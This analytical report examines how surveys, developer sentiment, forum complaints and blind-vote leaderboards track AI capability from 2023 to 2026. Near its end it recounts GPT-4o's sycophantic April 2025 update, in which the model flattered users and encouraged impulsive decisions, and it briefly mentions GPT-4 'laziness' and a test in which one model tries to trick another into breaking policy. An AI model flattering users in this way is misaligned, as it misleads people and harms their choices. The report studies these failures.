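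There is limited evidence that fear for jobs drove the fall in sentiment. Between 2024 and 2025, favourable opinion of AI among students fell from 72% to 53%, a steeper drop than among developers as a whole. But the share of students who thought AI threatened their jobs stayed at 15%, and the share who thought it didn't rose from 58% to 64%. Stack Overflow attributes the decline to experience with inaccurate, incomplete or confusing output. Working developers may feel differently. A third of respondents in 2026 were unhappy at work, but that question covered the whole job.

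Pressure from employers would push the answers the other way. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 60% of staff said their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity. Developers in such companies have a reason to use AI where it doesn't help, and perhaps to exaggerate their use, which could inflate reported use even when the tools haven't improved. Employer pressure can't explain why reported time savings fell, unless people felt freer to admit small savings to Atlassian than to their managers.

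Annual surveys also miss fast changes. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey came before the late-2025 reversal of opinion about agents, and the company published the next results in October 2026, after seven weeks of collecting answers. Comparing the two shows a two-point rise in favourable opinion, but not when it happened. Opinion might have fallen further and then recovered, or risen higher and then slipped back. The April 2026 survey helped to date the growth in agent use because Stack Overflow ran it between annual rounds.

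### Designing a survey for forecasters

METR mainly advises AI companies to define carefully what the survey should measure, and to ask about value instead of speed. Asking about value would correct for cases like the academic's website. But people find value harder to think about, and METR's three questions about it produced different medians. A company that switched between those questions from one round to the next might report a gain that came entirely from the wording.

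METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who use the tools. Managers can compare several employees and may be less attached to a particular tool. But in Atlassian's 2025 data, 70% of managers thought AI saved their team ten hours or more a week, almost the same share as among developers. This is some reason to doubt that managers' estimates are better, since managers who learn about savings from their teams will repeat their teams' errors.

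Surveying the same people repeatedly seems more promising, and METR wants to do this. It could then compare the 2.5-fold uplift that respondents forecast for March 2027 with what they report then. Respondents may also forecast more carefully if they know someone will check. Still, both figures would be opinions, and someone who expects a large gain may later believe she has had it.

METR suggests getting better answers about what AI is worth to people by paying some respondents to give it up for a month. A researcher could ask each person for the lowest payment she would accept, then draw an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she would get the money and lose access to AI. She would have a reason to answer truthfully, because if she asked for too much she could miss a payment she would have accepted, and if she asked for too little she could lose AI for less than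 it is worth to her. METR would also ask employers the same question, since they receive most of the benefit, and ask workers about other tools for comparison.

Surveys could also be more frequent without becoming expensive. With random samples, about 240 people per round would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in favourable opinion from 72% to 60%, while detecting a rise from 59.7% to 62% would take about 7,000. A small quarterly survey could therefore detect swings large enough to interest a forecaster, provided that its wording and recruitment method stayed the same. METR's survey was large enough for this, but it took too long to complete, and many respondents complained of fatigue.

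Chan and colleagues recommend regularly surveying researchers at AI companies as one way to measure how far AI has automated AI research. They consider such surveys easy to run because most companies already survey their staff and the answers reveal few commercial secrets. Companies could also compare teams to see, for instance, whether AI is helping capabilities researchers more than safety researchers.

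Chan and colleagues propose some questions about speed and hours saved, which would have the same problems as the surveys above. They also propose asking staff how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. This is closer to measuring capability, and staff can answer from what they have seen AI do, without estimating how long their own work would have taken. Another proposed question is how much AI will speed up progress over the next six months. The answers would be forecasts that others could later check.

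Even accurate answers from individual researchers wouldn't show how much a company's research had accelerated overall. METR notes that these answers leave out changes in how the company organises its work, as well as research that agents do by themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that when AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and no longer report time saved on it. A staff survey could then show gains levelling off while automation was advancing fastest.

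## Why did developers' opinion of coding agents reverse in late 2025?

The largest swing in developers' opinion of AI so far happened between two annual surveys, but dated posts and interviews show how it unfolded. In August 2025, many people took OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling. By January 2026, developers were telling one another that coding agents had transformed their profession. We know which models they were using and what METR and Epoch AI had measured by then, so this is probably the best available test of whether gains in capability show up in practitioner sentiment.

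### From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, more than two years after GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the next day, reported that early testers had praised the model but that the general response was underwhelming. François Fleuret of Meta saw a plateau, and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw diminishing returns. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes users posting examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance.

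Some of this anger had little to do with what the best version of GPT-5 could do. GPT-5 was a group of models, and software called a router decided whether a fast model or a slower, more capable one would answer. A user who got a poor answer from the fast model could easily conclude that OpenAI had stopped making progress. Other users missed the earlier GPT-4o, and Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring it back.

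The measurements looked much better. GPT-5 had set a record on METR's time horizon, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend". In a progress report that summer, METR (2025) noted that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which works out to a doubling about every six months over the 29 months between the two releases. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites a test of fixing real software problems, on which GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%.

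Most users compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, rather than with a model from 2023. GPT-5 and o3 scored about the same on several coding benchmarks. When companies release a better model every few months, each improvement looks small even if the improvements add up quickly.

In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, gave an interview that Fortune (2025) described as widely shared. He said it would take about a decade to make agents work as well as an employee or intern, and people remembered him for calling their output "slop". The full interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel), is more favourable. Karpathy used agents every day and found them good at routine code and at helping with a programming language he was new to. His harshest criticism came from using them on nanochat, his compact program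 for building a chatbot, which had unusually original code. He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) recalls that he used to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly speed him up. With the new model, it got most of his everyday coding problems right. The new GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The December holidays then gave Willison and many others time to experiment.

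Karpathy changed his mind during those weeks. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% in December. In January he wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", The Decoder reports. In February, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". That claim should be qualified because he was already using agents daily in October.

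Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimates that tens of thousands of programmers were announcing in December that agents had become really good. This figure is an impression rather than a count, and some developers noticed no such change. voltairesviceroy (2025), in *AI from the perspective of a software developer, year-end 2025*, wrote that no model since April had felt obviously smarter and that Opus 4.5 was "maybe a small step up".

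This developer's job helps explain the difference. It involved translating old database reports, which AI already did well, and dealing with server problems spread across too many code repositories for an agent to take over. A moderately better agent wouldn't have helped much with either task. The developer did notice that Opus 4.5 more often asked for missing information instead of inventing it, but thought better prompts might be the reason.

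Developers' behaviour could also change before their opinion did. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience recalls writing their last line of code by hand in late 2025, without realising at the time that it was the last.

### Did the models suddenly get better?

The time horizon shows no clear break. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 109 days after GPT-5 came out. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at the 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2025 gives a horizon of 4 hours for Opus 4.5, and METR measured 4 hours 50 minutes. The difference is about five weeks of extra progress, and METR's estimates aren't nearly precise enough to distinguish that from chance.

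ECI shows a similar pattern. According to Wiblin, it began rising two to three times as fast in September 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering arrived, and has kept that pace. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. Either way, the acceleration began more than a year before developers reported a turning point.

On this evidence, developers were late to notice steady progress. Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out, and many had presumably formed their opinion of agents from using earlier models. The new release and a free week then prompted them to try agents again.

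But developers may also have noticed a real jump that the averages hid. ECI covers so many fields that a sudden gain in agentic coding would move it only a little. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using reinforcement learning to improve the code their models write, especially inside Codex and Claude Code. METR's fixed scaffold could miss some of that improvement.

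Kirgis (2026) also argues in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that AI's real-world influence sped up dramatically, even if progress on some benchmarks didn't. Scores on computer-use tests had roughly doubled in six months. In a simulated customer service test, Kirgis had one model try to trick another into making exceptions to company policy. Earlier models fell for simple tricks, but the four newest never did. These are gains in handling messy situations, which a test with clean instructions can easily leave out.

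Researchers could help settle the matter by having developers compare Opus 4.5 and its predecessor blind, in the same version of Claude Code, to see whether they still reported a transformation. Nobody seems to have published such a test. A large hidden jump in basic coding ability is unlikely, because METR's tasks should have revealed it, but a jump in handling messy projects is harder to rule out.

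### How steady progress can cause a sudden change of mind

Developers could have been right that agents had suddenly become worth using even if the models improved at a constant pace. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability

P = r¹⁰⁰

With 98% reliability per step, P is 13%. With 99.5%, it is 61%.

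Suppose the task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30. If the agent fails, she has to do the whole task herself. Delegating therefore takes her 30 + (1 − P) × 120 minutes on average, which is less than 120 whenever P exceeds 30/120, or 25%. The table shows what happens as the agent's error rate per step keeps halving.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task | Average time if she delegates | Time saved |
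|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 148 minutes | −28 minutes |
| 98% | 13% | 134 minutes | −14 minutes |
| 99% | 37% | 106 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.5% | 61% | 77 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 99.75% | 78% | 57 minutes | 63 minutes |

The time an agent saves rises fairly smoothly with its reliability, but delegating a task becomes more sensible than doing it yourself at a reliability of about 98.6%. A developer who gave up on an agent at 98% won't see it reach 99%. If she tries again at 99.5%, its success rate will have risen from about one in eight to three in five, and the agent will seem to her to have changed overnight.

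In his October interview, Karpathy described reliability as a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% takes as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. He meant this as a reason to expect slow progress. On a 100-step task, however, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step almost never succeeds, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 37% of the time and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. Steady work can therefore produce no visible benefit for a long time and then a large one.

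Wiblin says opinion reversed in December because models had improved enough that mistakes at each step were rare, which finally made delegating a well-specified task faster than doing it. Willison (2026) had offered much the same explanation on January 4, writing that the models had improved incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". These accounts fit the threshold model, but developers would probably have described a real jump in capability in similar words.

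The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that errors are independent, when in practice they tend to cluster. An agent that makes 200 errors in 100 tasks of 100 steps each is 98% reliable per step. If its errors are independent, it completes about 13% of the tasks without error, but if they all fall in 20 tasks, it completes 80%. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton also found that consistency improved more slowly than accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that a single error rate, spread evenly across all tasks, describes agents well.

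Agents can also correct their own mistakes, so r should be the chance that a step introduces no error that remains at the end. A model that gets better at detecting its errors can cross the threshold without making fewer of them. Failed attempts may also contain usable code, which makes delegation worthwhile sooner.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. Suppose she misses one in five, and later loses 300 minutes to each of those instead of 120. She then loses an average of 156 minutes per failure, and delegating saves time only when the agent succeeds more than 42% of the time. A developer who doesn't know about her missed failures will start delegating and become enthusiastic too early.

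Even if the mechanism is right, it doesn't explain why so many developers changed their minds in the same few weeks. Their tasks differ in length. An agent that is 98% reliable at each step completes two thirds of 20-step tasks, while one that is 99.5% reliable completes fewer than 1% of 1,000-step tasks. Agents should therefore become reliable enough for different developers at different times, and overall opinion should shift gradually. Something must have synchronised the change, such as the release of a popular model, the holidays, or developers reading each other's posts.

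Willison's later experience with other kinds of work fits the threshold model. He counts three "inflection points" in the year after Opus 4.5's release. In the second, in the summer of 2026, models began to solve most problems for which he could define a goal and provide tools. In the third, that autumn, they became good at 3D modelling and at designing fun games. If a new kind of work crosses the threshold every few months, each announcement is good evidence of which tasks AI can now do, but weak evidence about whether progress has sped up.

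### Hype cycles and imitation

The hype cycle, developed by the research and consulting firm Gartner, is the best-known model of swings in opinion about technology. After a breakthrough, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint. They recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off as it becomes widely used. Five days after GPT-5's release, Futurism relayed a suggestion that OpenAI might have reached the trough.

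The hype cycle has a poor forecasting record. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved through the phases in roughly the expected order.

The model also includes no dates, so it can fit almost any rise and fall after the fact. In August 2025, a forecaster who believed AI was in the trough might have expected a recovery over several years, but opinion recovered in four months. Because the curve describes expectations, a trough can occur while capability is rising, flat or falling.

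Imitation and publicity explain more about the timing. Wiblin recalls that a series of Patel's interviews about what AI still lacked dominated industry discussion in October. By early 2026, the fashion had reversed. Willison describes a genre of posts announcing that coding agents "got good in November". One was by Max Woolf, a sceptic who had tried increasingly ambitious projects. *November Inflection* quotes Willison's sentence about the invisible line, so the two accounts don't independently support that explanation.

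A large number of posts can therefore contain much less information than it seems. If n opinions are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand posts are worth about ten. People who use the same model share real information as well as fashion, and a forecaster who reads only the posts can't separate the two.

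Some of the enthusiasm was excessive. Willison says he had a short bout of "LLM psychosis" over the holidays, when he started wildly ambitious projects to see how far he could push the agents. One was a version of JavaScript that ran inside Python, which he describes as buggy, slow and insecure. He has since quietly retired many of the others.

If publicity alone had caused the reversal, opinion should have fallen back once the novelty wore off. Willison wrote in November 2026 that he didn't expect to ever go back to typing most of his code by hand. He is only one developer, but growth in AI companies' revenue since December 2025 suggests that many others kept using the tools too.

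### How did opinion do in other episodes?

In late 2024, people were saying that AI had hit a "wall" because larger training runs no longer brought much improvement. They were partly right about training. According to Transformer, a former OpenAI researcher confirmed that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each involved about 100 times as much initial training as the model before, while GPT-5 didn't. But companies found other ways to improve their models, and overall progress got faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the start of the speed-up to when people were talking about the wall. Todd places that start in early 2024, somewhat before Wiblin does.

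The next big wave of excitement after Opus 4.5 came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability, so most developers had to judge it from the company's own results. On Anthropic's version of ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two or three months. Todd and Wiblin both considered the model's size a likely explanation, since it was perhaps five times as large as its predecessors. Wiblin found that progress returned to its earlier pace over the following two months.

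| Episode | What opinion said | What the measures showed | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wall" talk, late 2024 | Progress is running out | ECI was rising faster than before | The time horizon doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024 | False alarm |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | AI has reached a plateau | Time horizon on trend or slightly above it | The horizon doubled again by late November | False alarm |
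| Opus 4.5, winter 2025–26 | Agents suddenly work | Time horizon slightly above trend, ECI steady | Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February | Right about usefulness, doubtful about a jump |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Progress is accelerating | A jump on Anthropic's index | A return to the earlier pace by June, though METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress | Unclear |
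| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Willison can't decide whether it is another inflection point | A record ECI score | Too early to say | Opinion gave no early warning |

In the first two episodes, a forecaster who ignored opinion and extended the trend would have done better than one who followed opinion. In the third, the trend alone would have predicted Opus 4.5's time horizon well, but not how useful developers would find the model. Five cases are too few to establish how often opinion predicts correctly, especially since people remember these episodes because opinion was so loud. But they do suggest that developers' disappointment is a particularly poor sign of a slowdown.

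Developers' enthusiasm for Opus 4.5 also came too late to help forecasters much. METR published its estimate for the model in December, while enthusiasm was still growing, so only the earliest users' opinions came before it. Anthropic's November announcement quoted testers who said that tasks nearly impossible a few weeks before were now within reach, and Willison thinks this claim held up. But Anthropic chose which testers to quote, and early testers had also praised GPT-5.

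### Were forecasters following opinion or measurement?

In the first half of 2026, several forecasters moved their estimates of when AI will reach some milestone to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most detailed reasons. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

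Most of the reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave were measurements. They added METR's results for three new models and adopted its revised test. They also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland), partly because the revised test showed a faster trend than the old one.

Kokotajlo also revised his forecast partly because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, and he lowered this to one year. If the time horizon doubled every four months, this change alone would bring his date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his total revision. His model assumes that doublings get faster, so the true share was probably smaller. Lifland's date moved at least as far, though the update doesn't mention a similar change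 to his requirement.

The two also gave some weight to revenue and to the claims of researchers at AI companies who stood by their own early dates. They said they didn't put much weight on those claims, since many others expected progress to take longer.

Wiblin relied less on benchmarks when he shortened his timeline to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can) by about a year. He had already expected the time horizon to keep doubling every four months, so that trend didn't change his forecast. One of his reasons, based largely on what developers said, was that very useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. Others included revenue, Anthropic's reports of faster research, the jump with Mythos, and evidence that running the models cost less than he had thought.

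Revising a forecast because of such reports can be reasonable even when the models are on trend. Before December 2025, a forecaster could accept METR's figures and still doubt that an agent with a five-hour time horizon would be much use in a real job. Developers' experience with Opus 4.5 was evidence on that question, and it justified changing the estimate of how much capability an agent needs to be useful, which is roughly what Kokotajlo changed. A forecaster who also assumed faster progress because of the same enthusiastic posts would have counted that evidence twice.

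It was also becoming harder to correct opinion with measurements. In March 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote, in a post that Wiblin quotes, that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI arriving soon, and that people were "flying blind". METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models in the same months that enthusiasm was highest.

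## Can forum complaints and user votes detect real changes in a model?

Users regularly complain that an AI model has become worse since they started using it. In a few cases the company later published what had gone wrong and when, so we can check the complaints against its account. In most of these cases the company had changed the servers, settings or instructions around the model rather than the model itself, so performance fell even though the model's underlying capability stayed the same.

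### Claude's faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first fault to August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed around August 25. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made a model discard the most likely next token (a word or part of one).

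| Fault | When it was active | What it affected | When Anthropic confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, with the last fixes on September 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 9 |
| Stray characters and broken code | August 25 to 28 (Opus 4 and 4.1) or September 2 (Sonnet 4) | Some requests to these models | August 29 for Opus 4.1 |
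| Likeliest token discarded | About August 25 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 9 |

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and started investigating only late in the month. By then, developers were sharing examples widely on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's first notice covered only the Opus fault (reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, 2025). Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the notice notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic acknowledged the faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 in *Model output quality* (2025), 35 days after the first one began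 and 11 days after complaints spiked.

The earliest complaints may have had another cause. A fault in 0.8% of one model's requests seems too small to produce a general sense of decline, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of reliability, who also described capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August. The spike in complaints on August 29 is better evidence that complaints can detect real changes, because on that day a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sharply increased the number going to the wrong servers.

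Misrouting also tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while on Google's cloud platform the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Developers could therefore give conflicting reports about the same week that were all accurate.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users were reporting. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company attributes this to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults had appeared.

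### Two confirmed cases from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more mistakes, all in the software around the model. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long waits had made the program look frozen. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users complained of forgetfulness and repetition until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. From April 16 to 20, Anthropic also instructed Claude to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more, which made its code worse.

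Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through staff use or its evaluations. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the idle-session bug. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

Small drops like that are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 60% to 57%, an evaluator needs about 4,200 tasks for each version of the model, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Some developers now run their own checks. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots the share of coding tasks each agent solved every day. With 50 tasks a day and a true success rate of 60%, a tracker like this would have a 90% margin of error of about 11 points, so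 it could miss a drop that users had good reason to complain about.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that two months of complaints about Claude Code reflected real problems, but that the models did not cause them. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. A benchmark run through that interface could therefore have shown no decline while Claude Code users correctly reported one.

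Press coverage came later than the complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described users' anger on April 14, four days after Anthropic fixed the second mistake and two days before it made the third. A forecaster who dated the decline by the headlines would have placed it in one of the few weeks that spring when Claude Code was mostly working properly.

OpenAI found possible causes of a similar wave of complaints much faster. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) shows that OpenAI opened an investigation on May 15 and applied a remedy about eight hours later. OpenAI's Codex lead said the team had fixed two issues that could explain the decline over roughly the previous 48 hours. OpenAI didn't explain what the issues were, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, so outsiders can't tell how many users they affected.

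### Complaints without a clear cause

An investigation of user complaints can also find only small problems. Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, and OpenAI assigned a team of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large problem that would explain a steady decline, but did find that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and that a bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

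They also found that users were connecting more external tools, and that more sessions had become so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Accuracy fell each time it did this. Developers can therefore see worse results from an unchanged model as their projects and setups grow more complicated.

However, OpenAI's team had missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced a problem to a security feature that OpenAI shipped on October 1, 2025, and reported it in January 2026 with a way to reproduce it. The fault was active when OpenAI published its conclusion on October 31, but it can't explain the complaints from September.

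The argument about whether users or models have changed goes back to GPT-4. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied that the company had made GPT-4 worse and suggested that people notice more flaws when they use a model more heavily (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Vice President Denies They're Making ChatGPT Stupider*). That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether numbers were prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version did so 2.4% of the time. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

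The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the paper's test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would go from nearly perfect to nearly zero without losing any mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the earlier version scored 84% and the June version 51%, which is about what a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. The June version had therefore become worse at this task, partly because it no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step. In the coding test, many of the programs failed only because the June version added formatting marks around its code. The paper showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but it did not show that the model had become less capable in general, although many people took it as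 proof of decline.

Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and left code for them to finish. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December but said it hadn't updated the model since November 11. One developer found that GPT-4 wrote shorter answers when the prompt gave the date as December rather than May, which suggested that it had learned to slow down before the holidays, but another researcher couldn't reproduce the result. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version intended to reduce the laziness. Users had probably noticed a real fault, but many of them may have been comparing a model introduced in November with its predecessor, and they had no good evidence that the same model had been getting worse.

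### How informative is a burst of complaints?

How reliably complaints indicate a real fault depends on how common faults are and how often people complain when there isn't one. Brown observes that a thread asking whether Claude Code is getting worse attracts a lot of attention every few weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a serious fault in 2% of weeks, and that bursts of complaints occur in 80% of those weeks and 20% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, 16 bursts would coincide with a fault and 196 would not, so only 7.5% of bursts would indicate a real fault.

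The details of a complaint can matter more than the number of people who make it. Suppose that 2% of weeks have a fault, and that users post a reproducible example of a problem in 30% of those weeks and in 0.5% of the others. Such a post then raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 55%. A report of Thai characters in an English answer is this kind of evidence, unlike "it feels dumber today". Anthropic said that users who posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults of spring 2026.

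The rate of faults may be much higher than 2%, at least in some products. From August 2025 through April 2026, at least one of Anthropic's six confirmed problems was active on about 80 of 273 days, or roughly 30%. At that base rate, the same burst of complaints would indicate a fault 63% of the time. The 30% figure overstates the usual rate because the period begins and ends with a bad stretch, and because the first fault affected very few requests for weeks. Still, a forecaster who dismissed every complaint about Claude in those months would often have been wrong.

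### What blind votes can detect

Users' votes avoid one weakness of complaints, because the voter doesn't know which model she is judging. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable, using this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

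Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a 50-point lead has a 57% chance. About 400 votes between the two models would usually be enough to detect that lead. Detecting a 10-point lead, which corresponds to a 51.4% chance of winning, would take about 9,500 votes.

Blind votes can therefore show that people prefer one model's answers to another's for reasons other than brand loyalty or publicity. They are much worse at detecting temporary faults. Suppose a model normally wins 60% of its votes but only 30% when a fault affects its answer. If the fault affects 16% of answers, the win rate falls to about 55%, and detecting the change reliably would take about 1,700 votes from before the fault and another 1,700 from during it. If the fault affects 0.8% of answers, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, it would take about 650,000 votes from each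 period. Votes on the bare model also couldn't have revealed the Claude Code problems, which didn't affect it.

### Votes that rewarded the wrong thing

In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417, the second highest on LMArena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. When LMArena tested the publicly released version, it ranked 32nd. The votes correctly measured what visitors liked, but developers who chose Llama 4 because of its rating got a different model from the one visitors had rated.

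Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one entry, because companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Selecting the top score this way inflates ratings even when the versions are equally good. If each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will appear about 20 points better than it is. Votes cast after release would correct that error, but not the advantage of choosing a version that suits the site's visitors.

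Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. In their experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar requests. LMArena disputed several of the study's claims. Even so, a model's rating can rise partly because it was trained on the kind of request people type into LMArena, and those requests seldom resemble long tasks such as a week of work in an old codebase.

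Dishonest voters can also distort the rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model wrote an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time. In the paper's simulations, around a thousand dishonest votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking.

OpenAI learned that honest approval from users can also mislead. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the incident, explains that training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers, which weakened the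 signals that had previously limited flattery.

Users who tried OpenAI's update in a comparison test before its release seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days, users were posting examples of absurd praise. A person who rates one answer may enjoy being told that her plan is brilliant, and she learns that the praise is worthless only after several bad plans get the same response. The complaints on social media were better evidence here than the ratings, because people could compare many conversations and show others what was wrong.

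### Measuring the mood of forums automatically

Researchers tracking opinion over time usually have a program label each post as positive, negative or neutral. Leiter and colleagues did this with more than 300,000 tweets in *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (2023). Most tweets were positive, but sentiment had declined slightly since ChatGPT's release and was more negative in languages other than English. The decline came just before OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4, so it would have been a poor predictor of capability gains. In the Reddit study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the share of negative posts about OpenAI also rose over three years of large capability gains.

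Sentiment labels contain errors. In *Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (2018), Lin and colleagues tested sentiment tools on developers' writing. They found none reliable enough for their purpose, including one they had trained on sentences from Stack Overflow. Newer language models are probably better at this, but any remaining errors make swings in opinion look smaller than they are. Suppose a program recognises 80% of negative posts and wrongly labels 15% of the others as negative. If the true negative share rises from 20% to 30%, the measured share rises only from 28% to 34.5%.

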